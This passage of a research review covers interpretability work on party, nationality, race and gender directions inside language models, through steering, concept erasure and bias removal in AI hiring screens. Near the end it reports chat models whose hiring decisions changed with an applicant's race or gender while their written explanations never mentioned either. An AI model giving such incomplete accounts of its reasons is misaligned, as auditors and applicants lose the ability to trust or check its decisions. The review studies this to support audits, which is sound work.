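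Tam intervened at layer 18 because a push at the last layer, which had a higher AUC, would leave no later layers to act on it, and at layer 14 the party signal had only just stabilised. The pushes were 15 to 30 per cent of the activation's norm, which is its length as a vector. The 150 prompts were mostly unfinished sentences on issues that divide the parties. The table summarises four of them.

| Prompt | Push to the left | Push to the right | Removal of the direction |
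|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | Give everyone more equitable health care | Be a nightmare for taxpayers, according to a Republican congressman | Be a step back for patient care |
| Repealing Obamacare would | Be reckless, according to Democrat Harry Reid | Raise costs for the sick, with medical charities opposed | Cause a public health crisis |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | A grave threat to democracy, according to Barack Obama | A power grab by Trump, though constitutional | A disaster for democracy |
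| Bernie Sanders represents | The progressive wing of the Democrats | The radical left | Vermont in the Senate |

Steering reversed the model's stance on Medicare and on a $15 minimum wage. On the minimum wage, the model cited one think tank on the benefits and another on the costs. Both answers on Obamacare opposed repeal, and only the tone changed, from a politician's attack to a list of medical bodies. The answers about Sanders also differed in tone, one friendly and the other hostile.

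Some answers contained invented quotations from real people. When steered to the right by the smallest amount, the model attributed to Congressman Mo Brooks a prediction that taxes would rise by 20 to 30 per cent. Tam could find no source for such statements. She argues that the direction carries enough information to pick speakers from the matching political camp. But the model also invented a dated byline for a real commentator when the direction was removed, and Tam doesn't report how often it invents quotations without any intervention.

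Steering also changed answers to questions that don't mention politics. When asked where in the United States to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle if steered left. If steered right, it suggested Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa, and stressed low costs. When asked about the American Dream, it mentioned the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates if steered left and a conservative radio show if steered right.

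The printed examples are less orderly than Tam's description of the changes as "systematic and predictable" suggests. Pushing the model to the left produced an attack on enlarging the Supreme Court, and pushing it to the right produced a partial defence, although in 2020 the proposal came mainly from Democrats. Asked about the biggest challenge for young people, the model pushed to the right wrote about affordable housing and a living wage, which are more often Democratic themes. Tam does not report how many of the 150 answers moved the expected way. In a follow-up study, *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) acknowledges that steering sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect.

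### Prompts that did not move, and the lean after removal

According to Tam, steering had no effect on questions about which car to buy and which energy source to use at home. She concludes that the model's party information becomes active only on culturally loaded topics. The two energy answers are almost identical, but the car answers differ. The model recommended a Honda CR-V when steered left, and a list of cars that included a Tesla and a Toyota Prius when steered right. This difference runs against the usual stereotype of who drives electric and hybrid cars, which may be why Tam didn't count it as an effect. A rater who had to guess the steering direction from the answer alone, as GPT-4 did for Chen and colleagues, would have judged the car answers by the same standard as the answers about cities.

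Removing the direction made the answer about Sanders neutral but left others with a clear lean. Tam describes the answers on Obamacare and the Supreme Court as still leaning left, but the Supreme Court answer calls court-packing a disaster, which is a conservative position. The answer on Medicare is also conservative. Tam offers three possible explanations for any remaining lean to the left. The model may lean left in general, through weights that no single direction captures. It may represent party along several dimensions, of which the probe found one. Or later layers may restore the signal from copies elsewhere.

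Scores in *The Neutral Mask* suggest a fourth explanation for the lean. Setting the component along the direction to zero is neutral only if ordinary prompts score about zero. On the scale of the original probe, the average Democratic tweet scores −0.086 and the average Republican tweet 0.080. Tam ran 84 prompts through the same chat model, including one about cooking steak, and their average score was 0.169, but the model's answers were balanced. A score of 0.169 therefore doesn't indicate a Republican slant here, and setting it to zero pushes the model left by about as much as the gap between the two parties' average tweets. Replacing the component with its average over neutral prompts would show whether this explains the lean.

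The steering pushes were probably larger still. *The Neutral Mask* gives a score of 1.253 for one prompt in the base version of Llama, before its training as a chat model. If the direction has length 1, this score is the length of the activation's component along it, so the norm of the whole activation was at least 1.253. A push of 15 per cent of that norm would be at least 0.19, which is more than the gap of 0.166 between the parties' average tweets. The real norm was probably several times greater than 1.253, because one component is usually a small part of an activation. If the chat version's activations are similar in size, even the gentlest push may have taken them far beyond the score of any real tweet.

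### Comparison with random directions

A push that large might change a model's answers regardless of its direction. The usual control, which Tam does not report, is to push equally hard in a random direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random push typically has a component along the party direction of only about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of its length, so its effects come from its size.

Her direction may also partly encode individual members' habits, since she doesn't mention keeping each member's tweets in one fold. A control better suited to tweets would deal with both problems: divide the members into two random groups with equal numbers from each party, train a probe to tell the groups apart, and steer with its weights. If this steering also produced invented quotations, party could not be the cause. Both groups' tweets come from members of Congress, so a strong push towards either group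 may simply make the model write political news.

Steering in a random direction affects some models more than others, so each model needs its own random baseline. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steered models between Chinese and English, found that random directions moved some of the larger Qwen models substantially towards English, though the language direction still had a stronger effect.

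*Geometric Representations of African Languages* includes a random-direction control for nationality. For each of four African countries, the researchers wrote 200 pairs of English sentences, each matching a sentence about the country's culture with one about a Western equivalent, and took the difference of means at layer 24 of Gemma 4 31B. They gave the model 40 prompts, nearly all about an unnamed country's culture, and sampled five answers to each. Asked for the nickname of "this country's" football team, the unsteered model gave Australia's Socceroos. Steering along the four directions produced the correct Nigerian, Ghanaian, Kenyan and South African nicknames, while steering along a random direction produced England's Three Lions.

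| Direction | Answers about that country (per cent) | With random directions (per cent) | Stricter count (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 89 | 8 | 62 |
| South Africa | 79 | 8 | 55 |
| Ghana | 71 | 4 | 44 |
| Kenya | 68 | 5 | 54 |

The main count includes an answer if either a word list or a language model linked it to the country, and the stricter count requires both. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each direction using the same prompts for which they report results. This inflates the figures somewhat, but far too little to explain the gap between 68 and 5 per cent.

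Steering along random directions also damaged the text more than steering towards a country, even when the pushes were equally long. At a strength of 50, all answers steered towards a country passed a simple check that flagged repetition and very short answers. About 85 per cent passed for the random directions overall, and 56.5 per cent for the worst of them.

The random baseline shows that not every strong push makes Gemma write about Nigeria. It can't show that the direction is specific to Nigeria, because the sentences used to find it contrast Nigeria with the West and so include whatever Nigeria shares with its neighbours. Steering with the directions for the other three countries tests this. At a strength of 30, the Ghana direction produced Nigerian content in 39.1 per cent of answers and Ghanaian content in 38.6 per cent. At 50 it was much more specific, with 15 per cent Nigerian and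 71 per cent Ghanaian. Some of the overlap reflects what the countries share, such as suya, a spicy grilled meat eaten in both. Contrasting Nigerian with Ghanaian sentences would remove these shared features from the direction. The race direction that moved a model's guesses from France to Nigeria would need both a random baseline and a comparison with other directions of its kind.

### Steering towards a culture or a caricature

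*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* compares steering with prompting rather than with random directions. Its directions come from sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. For each of 22 countries, the researchers averaged the feature values over about 200 statements on its culture and subtracted the average for the other countries. They steered three models writing recipes, stories and other short pieces, and compared the results with those from the prompt "I am from" followed by the country's name.

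Two language models judged the texts. For Gemma-2-9B, they found the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48 per cent of comparisons and the prompted text in 24 per cent, with the rest tied. This comparison favours steering, because the researchers had already set the strength for each country at the lowest level where steering scored higher than prompting on cultural faithfulness. They also did not steer along random directions, so the study can't show how much of the change would occur with any direction, although a random one is unlikely to make stories more Thai.

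Steering can also make the text more stereotyped, as the sample texts show. With no intervention, Gemma wrote about a boy called Leo who flies a kite he built with his grandfather. When told that the user was from Egypt, it called the boy Youssef and put him in the desert. When it was also steered towards Egypt, the boy became Ka-Ra, and his wooden kite bore hieroglyphs and an image of the god Horus. The judges rated this version slightly more faithful to Egyptian culture than the Youssef version (6 out of 10, against 5). With steering towards India, a review of an imaginary gadget described a spiritual cooker that smelled of turmeric.

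Such results are partly built into the method. Subtracting the other countries' average removes what Egyptians have in common with everyone else, such as flying kites with their grandfathers. The remaining direction represents what sets Egypt apart in the statements, about half of which GPT-4.1 wrote to bring out distinctive customs. Steering along this direction exaggerates those differences, and the researchers warn that steering too strongly can produce caricatures. The same applies to any direction that comes from a difference between groups, including those for race, gender and party.

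Steering text towards Japan also made it more similar to the South Korean and Chinese profiles, and the features that East Asian countries shared were mostly about China. The researchers interpret this as a sign that steering amplifies a coherent cultural region, but it could equally mean that the "Japan" direction encodes a good deal of information about China.

### More than one left and right

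Party directions can mix concepts because "left" and "right" each combine positions on several issues. France's National Front, for example, was known as a far-right party but had left-leaning economic policies. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore built separate directions for four contrasts: economic equality versus markets, globalism versus the nation, liberty versus authority, and progress versus tradition. They had GPT-4o comment on 970 news headlines from both sides of each contrast, then used its statements to find the directions in eight models with one to eight billion parameters.

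In layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, the direction for economic equality had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for authority, although the researchers class equality as left-wing and authority as right-wing. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. Steering towards equality would therefore also steer towards authority at layer 8, but not at layer 28. Part of the early overlap may come from shared vocabulary rather than shared meaning, because early layers tend to respond to individual words and the researchers' word lists include "regulation" under both equality and authority.

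The researchers steered at layers 15 to 25 and asked Mistral-7B how inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. The model challenged the idea when steered to the economic left and agreed enthusiastically when steered to the right with a strength of 2. At 2.5, it wrote little except repeated phrases such as "fully support" and "agree". Agreeing is also the right-wing answer to this question, so the right-wing direction may partly encode agreement with the user. Asking how inheritance tax is legitimate, with the same steering to the right, would separate agreement from right-wing views, because agreeing would then be the left-wing answer.

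Some prompts, including ones on health care, were hard to steer. The researchers suspect that the economic direction reflects American debates because their headlines were mainly American. A direction for "left" could fail on topics where the left-wing position differs between countries.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested whether a political direction carries over to other languages. They gave seven models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements, in 14 languages. They then steered one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, in five of those languages (English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French). Each direction was the difference between mean activations on liberal and conservative English texts, calculated separately for 256 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. In English, steering moved the answers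 towards the chosen ideology under all 11 wordings of the prompt. The directions also shifted the answers in the other four languages, so they probably capture more than English political vocabulary.

The side effects varied by language. The table gives the average number of refusals and irrelevant answers at a strength of 25.

| Language | No steering | Towards conservative | Towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
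| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

Steering towards liberal made many answers unusable in Turkish, and steering towards conservative did the same in Romanian. English showed almost no side effects, so a test in English alone would have missed the problem. When many answers are lost, the average position of the rest is hard to interpret, since it may have shifted partly because particular questions dropped out.

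### Three explanations of a side effect

Side effects are common even when steering along directions that have nothing to do with social groups. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models along directions for behaviours such as thoroughness and had another model rate the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs of steering direction and rated behaviour they tested showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007. About 64 per cent of the variation came from answers becoming either longer and more elaborate or terser. A race direction that makes answers more elaborate is therefore, on its own, little evidence that the model explains things differently to people of different races.

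Steering towards one trait often changed a second trait, while steering towards the second had no effect on the first or the opposite effect. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness, for example, made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two directions explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects. Finding that the race and nationality directions are nearly at right angles therefore doesn't show that steering along the race direction leaves nationality unchanged.

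Three explanations could account for a side effect such as the model recommending Portland. The direction may mix party with another concept, such as city life. Or the associated content may belong to the category. A Nigeria direction that never made the model more likely to mention Nigerian food would be a poor one, and one could argue that liking certain cities is part of what "Democrat" means in American culture. Or steering may have pushed the activations outside their normal range, where the model's behaviour is weak evidence of how it works on ordinary text.

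*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how the last of these can happen. A network may contain "hidden pathways", which are inactive on ordinary inputs but influence the output when an intervention activates them. Llama may have hidden pathways for party affiliation. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam identified five features that respond to partisan talking points in tweets, and none of them was active in the chat model on any of the 84 prompts. Steering that activated these features would make the model behave in a way that it never does on those prompts.

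Researchers can measure how unusual the steered activations are. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), interventions on Gemma 3 left activations with a cosine above 0.99 to the originals and changed their norms by at most 10 per cent, which was within the natural variation between inputs. Equally large shifts at the next token had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence, so unusual activations alone could not explain the result. For a party direction, researchers should also check the component along the direction itself, because an activation can look normal overall while its party score is ten times that of any real text. Another option, used in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), is to move activations along the curved surface on which natural activations lie instead of in a straight line.

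Each pair of explanations needs its own control. The table shows them for the recommendation of Portland after a push to the left.

| Explanations to separate | Control | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed concepts or category content | Rebuild the direction from tweets by members whose districts are equally urban in both parties | If Portland disappears, the direction mixed party with city life. If it stays, it may belong to the category |
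| Mixed concepts or abnormal activations | Keep the push within the range of real tweets, and try random directions at full strength | If a smaller effect remains and random pushes have none, mixing is likelier. If the effect vanishes or random pushes reproduce it, abnormal activations are likelier |
| Category content or abnormal activations | Write "I'm a Democrat" in the prompt and don't steer | If the model suggests the same cities, the content goes with the category. If it doesn't, the push is the likelier cause |

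None of these controls is perfect. Rebuilding the direction from balanced tweets may fail if the model's own directions for party and city life are close together, as those for service and food were in Klein's restaurant reviews. A chat model may also have learned not to vary its advice with a stated party, so unchanged advice after "I'm a Democrat" is weaker evidence than changed advice.

Whether a steering effect reflects mixed concepts or the content of the category also depends on the labelling rule. Tam's labels record which party a member of Congress belongs to, and a Democrat who moves from Portland to Tulsa is still a Democrat, so under that rule the recommendation of Portland is a side effect. For a race direction, whether a change of neighbourhood, name or dialect counts as a side effect depends on which account of race the researcher accepts, and steering experiments cannot settle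 that question.

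## Removing race and gender directions from decisions

Removing a race or gender direction, like steering along it, can show whether a model's decisions depend on what that direction encodes. Removal is also a possible remedy for discrimination, and many of the researchers who developed it had that use in mind.

### From word embeddings to language models

When Bolukbasi and colleagues deleted the gender direction from word embeddings, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information was left. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" before the edit and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", and had an algorithm sort their edited embeddings into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original leanings with 92.5 per cent accuracy, down from 99.9 per cent before the edit. "Nurse" was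 still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", because deleting one direction hardly changes the distances between most words.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeated the deletion, each time training a new linear classifier for gender on what remained and deleting its direction. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network could still recover gender with 85 per cent accuracy. Repeated rounds may not be necessary, because Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single deletion along the difference between the two gender classes' means kept linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds did, and changed other relationships between words less.

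Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why the means matter. A linear classifier trained in the usual way can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

edited h = h − W⁺PW(h − m)

Here m is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that correlates with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a label with two classes, the method removes one direction.

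When researchers remove information from a model to test whether the model uses it, the edit should change as little else as possible. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder method raised the error to 3.24. A researcher using only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

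They also removed gender from BERT's activations for the collection of biographies that Klein later used. Before the edit, a classifier's rate of recognising people's professions typically differed by 0.198 between men and women. The edit lowered this gap to 0.084, while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

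It may seem odd that a linear classifier can treat men and women so differently when no linear classifier can tell them apart. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved a result that can explain it. If gender and profession are associated, an edit can't equalise the averages for men and women both overall and within each profession, unless it also removes all linear information about profession. An invented example shows the conflict. Suppose 80 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men are nurses, everyone else is a surgeon, and one activation value has these averages after the edit:

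| | Nurses | Surgeons | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Men | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Men and women have the same average value overall, so the value doesn't help predict gender across the whole sample. Among nurses, however, men's average is 0.6 higher. A classifier that labels everyone above 0.5 a nurse would correctly label the typical male nurse but not the typical female one.

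He and colleagues confirmed the problem in image models, where hidden attributes were still readable within groups after the edit. Ravfogel and colleagues had foreseen it, and in their experiments on professions they trained each round's gender classifier on people from a single profession.

### A midpoint edit for hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed race and gender directions from chat models that screen job applicants. They gave each model real CVs from information technology workers and asked whether to interview the applicant. They varied the name on each CV to suggest a Black or White man or woman, so any difference in interview rates came from the names.

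When short prompts told the models not to discriminate, the gaps were small, at about 2 percentage points or less in the four open models. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The study's headline figure is a gap of up to 12 points, but gaps reached 15 points with some combinations of model, company details and anti-discrimination instruction.

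Whenever such gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. The gaps were about as large without the passages about diversity in Meta's description. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

The researchers did not take their race and gender directions from the CVs. They used a separate set of short decision scenarios that a language model had written. At each layer, they subtracted one group's average activation from the other's, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction u. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. While the model read a CV, they changed every activation v at every token and layer:

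edited v = v − (v·u − b)u

They subtracted a similar term for gender. This method, affine concept editing, comes from Thomas Marshall and colleagues' work on why models refuse requests.

Suppose White applicants average 4 along the race direction and Black applicants average 0, so the midpoint is 2. An applicant at 3 is 1 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 1 and leaves 2. An applicant at −1 also ends up at 2. Simply deleting the direction would set both applicants to 0, the average for Black applicants, so the model would treat everyone as a typical Black applicant along this direction.

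Deletion can do more damage than the midpoint edit if both averages are far from zero. With averages of 104 and 100, deletion would move everyone about 100 units away from any normal activation, while the midpoint edit would move a typical applicant by 2. This may be why deletion left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, although it worked in Gemma 2 27B and Mistral. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma 3 was more sensitive because its activations are unusually large.

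The midpoint edit usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point, and always to under 2.5 points. The table shows how much the edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and how it changed the share of applicants the models would interview under the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before (per cent) | MMLU after (per cent) | Interviews before (per cent) | Interviews after (per cent) |
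|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92 | 79.82 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67 | 75.19 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29 | 76.18 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19 | 69.48 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates primarily to the correction of bias. For Gemma 3 12B, that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the edit probably also made the model more lenient in general. Its average interview rate rose by 13.5 points. Even if its race and gender gaps had both been 15 points, the largest in the study, and had simply added up, raising everyone to the rate for Black women, the most favoured group, would have increased the average by 15 points. An edit that places everyone halfway between the groups should increase it by much less. With the short prompts, no model's average changed by more than 1.8 points.

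Race may also remain decodable after the edit. Suppose the two groups' averages differ by (2, 2) and the two activation values have standard deviations of 1 and 2. Dividing the difference by these gives a direction proportional to (2, 1). Holding the component along that direction constant still leaves the averages (−0.4, 0.8) apart, and by Belrose and colleagues' theorem a linear probe could detect that difference. The edit can still serve its purpose, which is to stop race from affecting the decision, but closing the gap in decisions is not evidence that the model no longer has the information.

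### When a college stands in for race

CVs with the names removed may still contain other cues to race. Karvonen and Marks tested one such cue by adding a line about membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised CVs. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the midpoint edit greatly reduced the gaps.

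The researchers acknowledge that a college also suggests prestige, region and academic focus. Their best evidence that race was involved is that the directions came from names in an unrelated dataset. This is good evidence that the names and the colleges have something in common inside the models, but weaker evidence that it is race alone, because both also suggest social class. Morehouse is also a men's college, so comparing it with Emory changes the evidence about gender too.

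Similar standing on paper may not be similar standing in a model, which could rate Howard's graduates above Georgetown's for technology jobs for reasons unrelated to race. The edit changes every token at every layer, so it might also make a model less sensitive to small details of any kind. Further comparisons could separate these explanations. The table gives invented gaps in interview rates, in percentage points:

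| Comparison | Gap before the edit | After, if the direction carries only race | After, if it also carries prestige | After, if the edit dulls all details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard or Georgetown | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two mostly White colleges, one more prestigious | 10 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| A relevant certificate or none | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

The Howard comparison gives the same result in all three cases, so only the other two comparisons can show whether the edit is specific to race. They also matter to an employer, who may want the model to stop considering race without also ignoring a certificate. MMLU scores can't show whether the model has started ignoring certificates, because the test doesn't involve comparing applicants.

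### Race subspaces that did not always carry over

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They wrote short profiles of university and job applicants, each with a name that suggested the applicant was White, Black, Latino or Asian. Gemma accepted 62 per cent of the university applicants with White names but 50 per cent of those with Black names, the reverse of the pattern in the larger models. Telling it not to discriminate made the gaps larger or led it to reject almost everyone.

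To measure bias, the researchers took the model's four decisions for each set of qualifications, one per race, and calculated their standard deviation, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. They averaged these standard deviations and multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if every set of qualifications gets two acceptances and two rejections.

They looked for a subspace, which is a set of many directions, instead of a single direction. Suppose Gemma would admit Scott but reject him if his name were Deandre. The training procedure replaces part of the activation for Scott's application with the same part from an application by someone called Deandre, whose grades may be different. It then adjusts which part it replaces until Gemma makes the decision it would make for an applicant with Scott's grades and Deandre's name. The best subspace for university admissions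 produced the intended decision 85 per cent of the time. It had 500 dimensions, about a quarter of Gemma's 2,048.

To remove race, Nguyen and Tan either deleted this subspace or replaced its contents with their average over all races. They edited one layer, at the prompt's final token. The table shows the results for Gemma's university admissions decisions.

| Edit | Bias score | Applicants admitted (per cent) |
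|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55 |
| Average within the race subspace | 5.8 | 60 |
| Delete the race subspace | 2.6 | 63 |
| Delete a random subspace of the same size | 0 | 0 |

A bias score needs an acceptance rate next to it, as the last row shows, because a model that rejects everyone treats all races alike. In hiring, averaging lowered Gemma's score from 8.6 to 5.3, while deletion made it reject everyone. For Llama, averaging reduced the admissions score by about a third but worsened the hiring score from 26.8 to 37.8. It also reversed Llama's hiring preference, as the share of Asian applicants it would hire fell from 83 to 20 per cent and the share of White applicants rose from 50 to 85 per cent.

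The researchers then tested whether Gemma's admissions subspace worked in other settings. Using it for hiring reduced the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7, but deleting a random subspace reduced the score to 4.0 at a similar acceptance rate, so most of the improvement did not depend on identifying a subspace for race. When applicants' details appeared in a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, averaging within the subspace cut the admission rate from 41 to 4 per cent. A subspace trained on lists worked fairly well on paragraphs, and the researchers could not explain the asymmetry.

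When the prompt stated the applicant's race instead of giving a name, Gemma admitted only 19 per cent of White applicants, compared with 62 per cent of those with White names. Averaging within the race subspace reduced the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the whole activation did about as well. Since the stated word and the names affected decisions so differently, a subspace trained on names might well miss how Gemma handles the word. This is consistent with Tonneau and colleagues' finding that different cues to the same race can have opposite effects on a model's advice.

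### Why the two edits had different results

The two studies differ in many ways, so no single explanation is certain. One difference is where the researchers intervened. Nguyen and Tan edited the final token at one layer, so later layers could still draw information about the name from earlier tokens. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer, which prevents this along the direction they had found.

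The methods for finding race also differ. A difference of averages measures how the two groups' activations differ, whereas Nguyen and Tan's procedure searches for any subspace that reproduces a change in the decision. With 500 dimensions and about 2,000 training examples, the procedure may have learned features of one prompt's layout. A subspace that takes up a quarter of the activation probably contains much that is unrelated to race, so editing it is risky. The larger models in the other study may also be less disrupted by edits.

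Some of the difference may come from using different measures of success. Suppose a model interviews only the Black applicant for half the CVs and only the White applicant for the other half. The gap in interview rates is then 0, but race changes every decision, and Nguyen and Tan's score would be 50. So even with a gap under 1 point, the larger models could still be making race-based decisions that cancel out. Reporting how many individual decisions still change with the name would show whether they are.

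Researchers could test the other explanations by applying the midpoint edit to Gemma 2B on the admissions prompts, first at every token and layer and then only at the final token of one layer. If the edit worked only in the first case, where it was applied would be the most likely reason for the difference.

### Where an edit has to act

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, found some evidence that where an edit is made matters more for race than for gender. They asked OLMo-7B to describe imaginary patients with particular diseases. For multiple sclerosis, 94 per cent of the imaginary patients were women, compared with about 76 per cent of real patients in the United States. The researchers then took an MLP's output for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male", strengthened it, and inserted it at the name of the disease.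 With this edit at layer 18 alone, the model made every patient a man. Inserting the output for "prostate" from a prompt about prostate cancer had the same effect.

Editing one layer changed race less reliably than gender. Inserting race had some effect at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20, but editing several neighbouring layers together worked better. If information about race is similarly spread across layers in Gemma 2B, editing a single layer would leave part of it in place. The evidence for this is indirect, because Ahsan and colleagues studied only one model and inserted information instead of removing it. Inserting "male" in one place can change the output even if the model also has information about gender elsewhere.

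Their insertions also changed medical judgements. The team took 1,000 hospital notes on women with anxiety, replaced the gendered words with "patient", and asked OLMo whether the patient was at risk of depression. It answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with "Female" inserted than with "Male", and 8.25 points more often with "Black" than with "White". Stating the category in the prompt gave a similar result for gender (3.6 points) but only about half the effect for race (4.3 points). The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because the researchers doubled the inserted activations, which may have exaggerated the effect of race, and the words "Black" and "White" also name colours.

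The layer where a probe reads a direction best is not necessarily the best layer at which to remove it. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) compared where probes detect stereotypes with where activations affect the answer, in three models and four languages. The stereotypes concerned gender identity, age, disability and three other categories, but not race or nationality. Probes distinguished stereotyped answers from correct ones best in the middle layers. The estimated effect of activations on the answer peaked at the final layer, later by 36 to 53 per cent of the model's depth. A late peak is not surprising, since the answer is computed directly from the final layer's activations.

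The team then removed individual features that a sparse autoencoder had found, such as one for gendered pronouns, and measured how stereotyped the model's output was. Most of the features that the team could check against a description matched the category they had been selected for. Yet removing a feature did not reliably reduce stereotyping. For disability, removing features from one autoencoder for Llama increased the bias score by 0.28 on average. A feature that responds to a group may support a stereotype or help to counter it, and a probe can't show which. No feature had consistent effects across categories, and only 6 to 18 per cent did across languages.

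### What follows when a gap closes

If removing a direction closes a gap and random edits of the same size do not, then something along that direction affected the decision. As with steering, this doesn't identify what the direction represents. Removing a race direction that also encodes prestige would close the gap between Howard and Georgetown whether the model had responded to race or to prestige.

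The model may also have other ways to use race, even if the midpoint edit closes the gap. The researchers tested the edit with particular names, colleges and prompts, and the unedited models had shown almost no gap until the prompt included a company description. Another change of prompt might lead the model to use race in a way that the edit doesn't prevent. The neural network that recovered gender after 35 deletions relied on information that no linear classifier could use, and a language model's later layers, which are nonlinear too, might use such information. Flipping neurons to correct racial labels also failed more often when Hu and colleagues had found the neurons through indirect cues.

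Two routes can also offset each other. If one favours Black applicants by 11 points and another favours White applicants by 4, the model favours Black applicants by 7. Removing only the first route would leave the model favouring White applicants by 4. This might be why Llama's gap in hiring reversed, although a badly chosen subspace could also explain it. Researchers could look for a second route by keeping the edit in place and signalling race in a way that wasn't used to find the direction, such as dialect. If a gap returned, that would show that the edit had missed something, and the placebo edits described earlier could help to establish whether it was race.

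## What probes can contribute to an audit for demographic reasoning

Someone auditing a model that screens job applicants may want to know whether the model infers an applicant's race or gender, whether that inference changes its decisions, and whether the change is wrongful. A probe can help show that the model infers the category. If the auditor also removes or patches the probe's direction, the results can help show that the inference changes decisions. No probe can show that a change is wrongful, because that depends on the law, the purpose of the decision and what people consider fair.

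A chatbot that suggests a suit for a party because it takes the user for a man has used gender, but the user may welcome the suggestion. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, the gaps favoured Black applicants and women. One of their prompts told the model neither to favour historically disadvantaged groups nor to discriminate against them, so a model that still showed such a gap was not following its instructions. People who disagree about whether such preferences are right could still agree on the size of the gap. A model can also discriminate without inferring anyone's demographic category. For example, a model that rejects everyone with a two-year break in employment will probably reject more mothers than fathers.

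### What answers and written reasons can miss

The easiest way to audit a model is to read the reasons it gives. Karvonen and Marks did this for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in settings where interview rates differed significantly between groups. They searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering, in a setting where it invited Black applicants and women 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, its decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, but none of its explanations mentioned either.

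One of these CVs describes an IT specialist with about 20 years of experience, mostly in the military. When the name was Tamika Williams, Claude recommended an interview despite the unpolished CV, citing the applicant's long experience, engineering degree and leadership. When the name was Todd Baker, it listed much the same strengths but rejected the applicant, citing the outdated format, the military background and a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own. The names differ in both race and gender, so we can't tell from this pair which mattered, and a borderline applicant might get two different answers even under the same name. The gap in interview rates across many CVs is therefore stronger evidence than any single pair.

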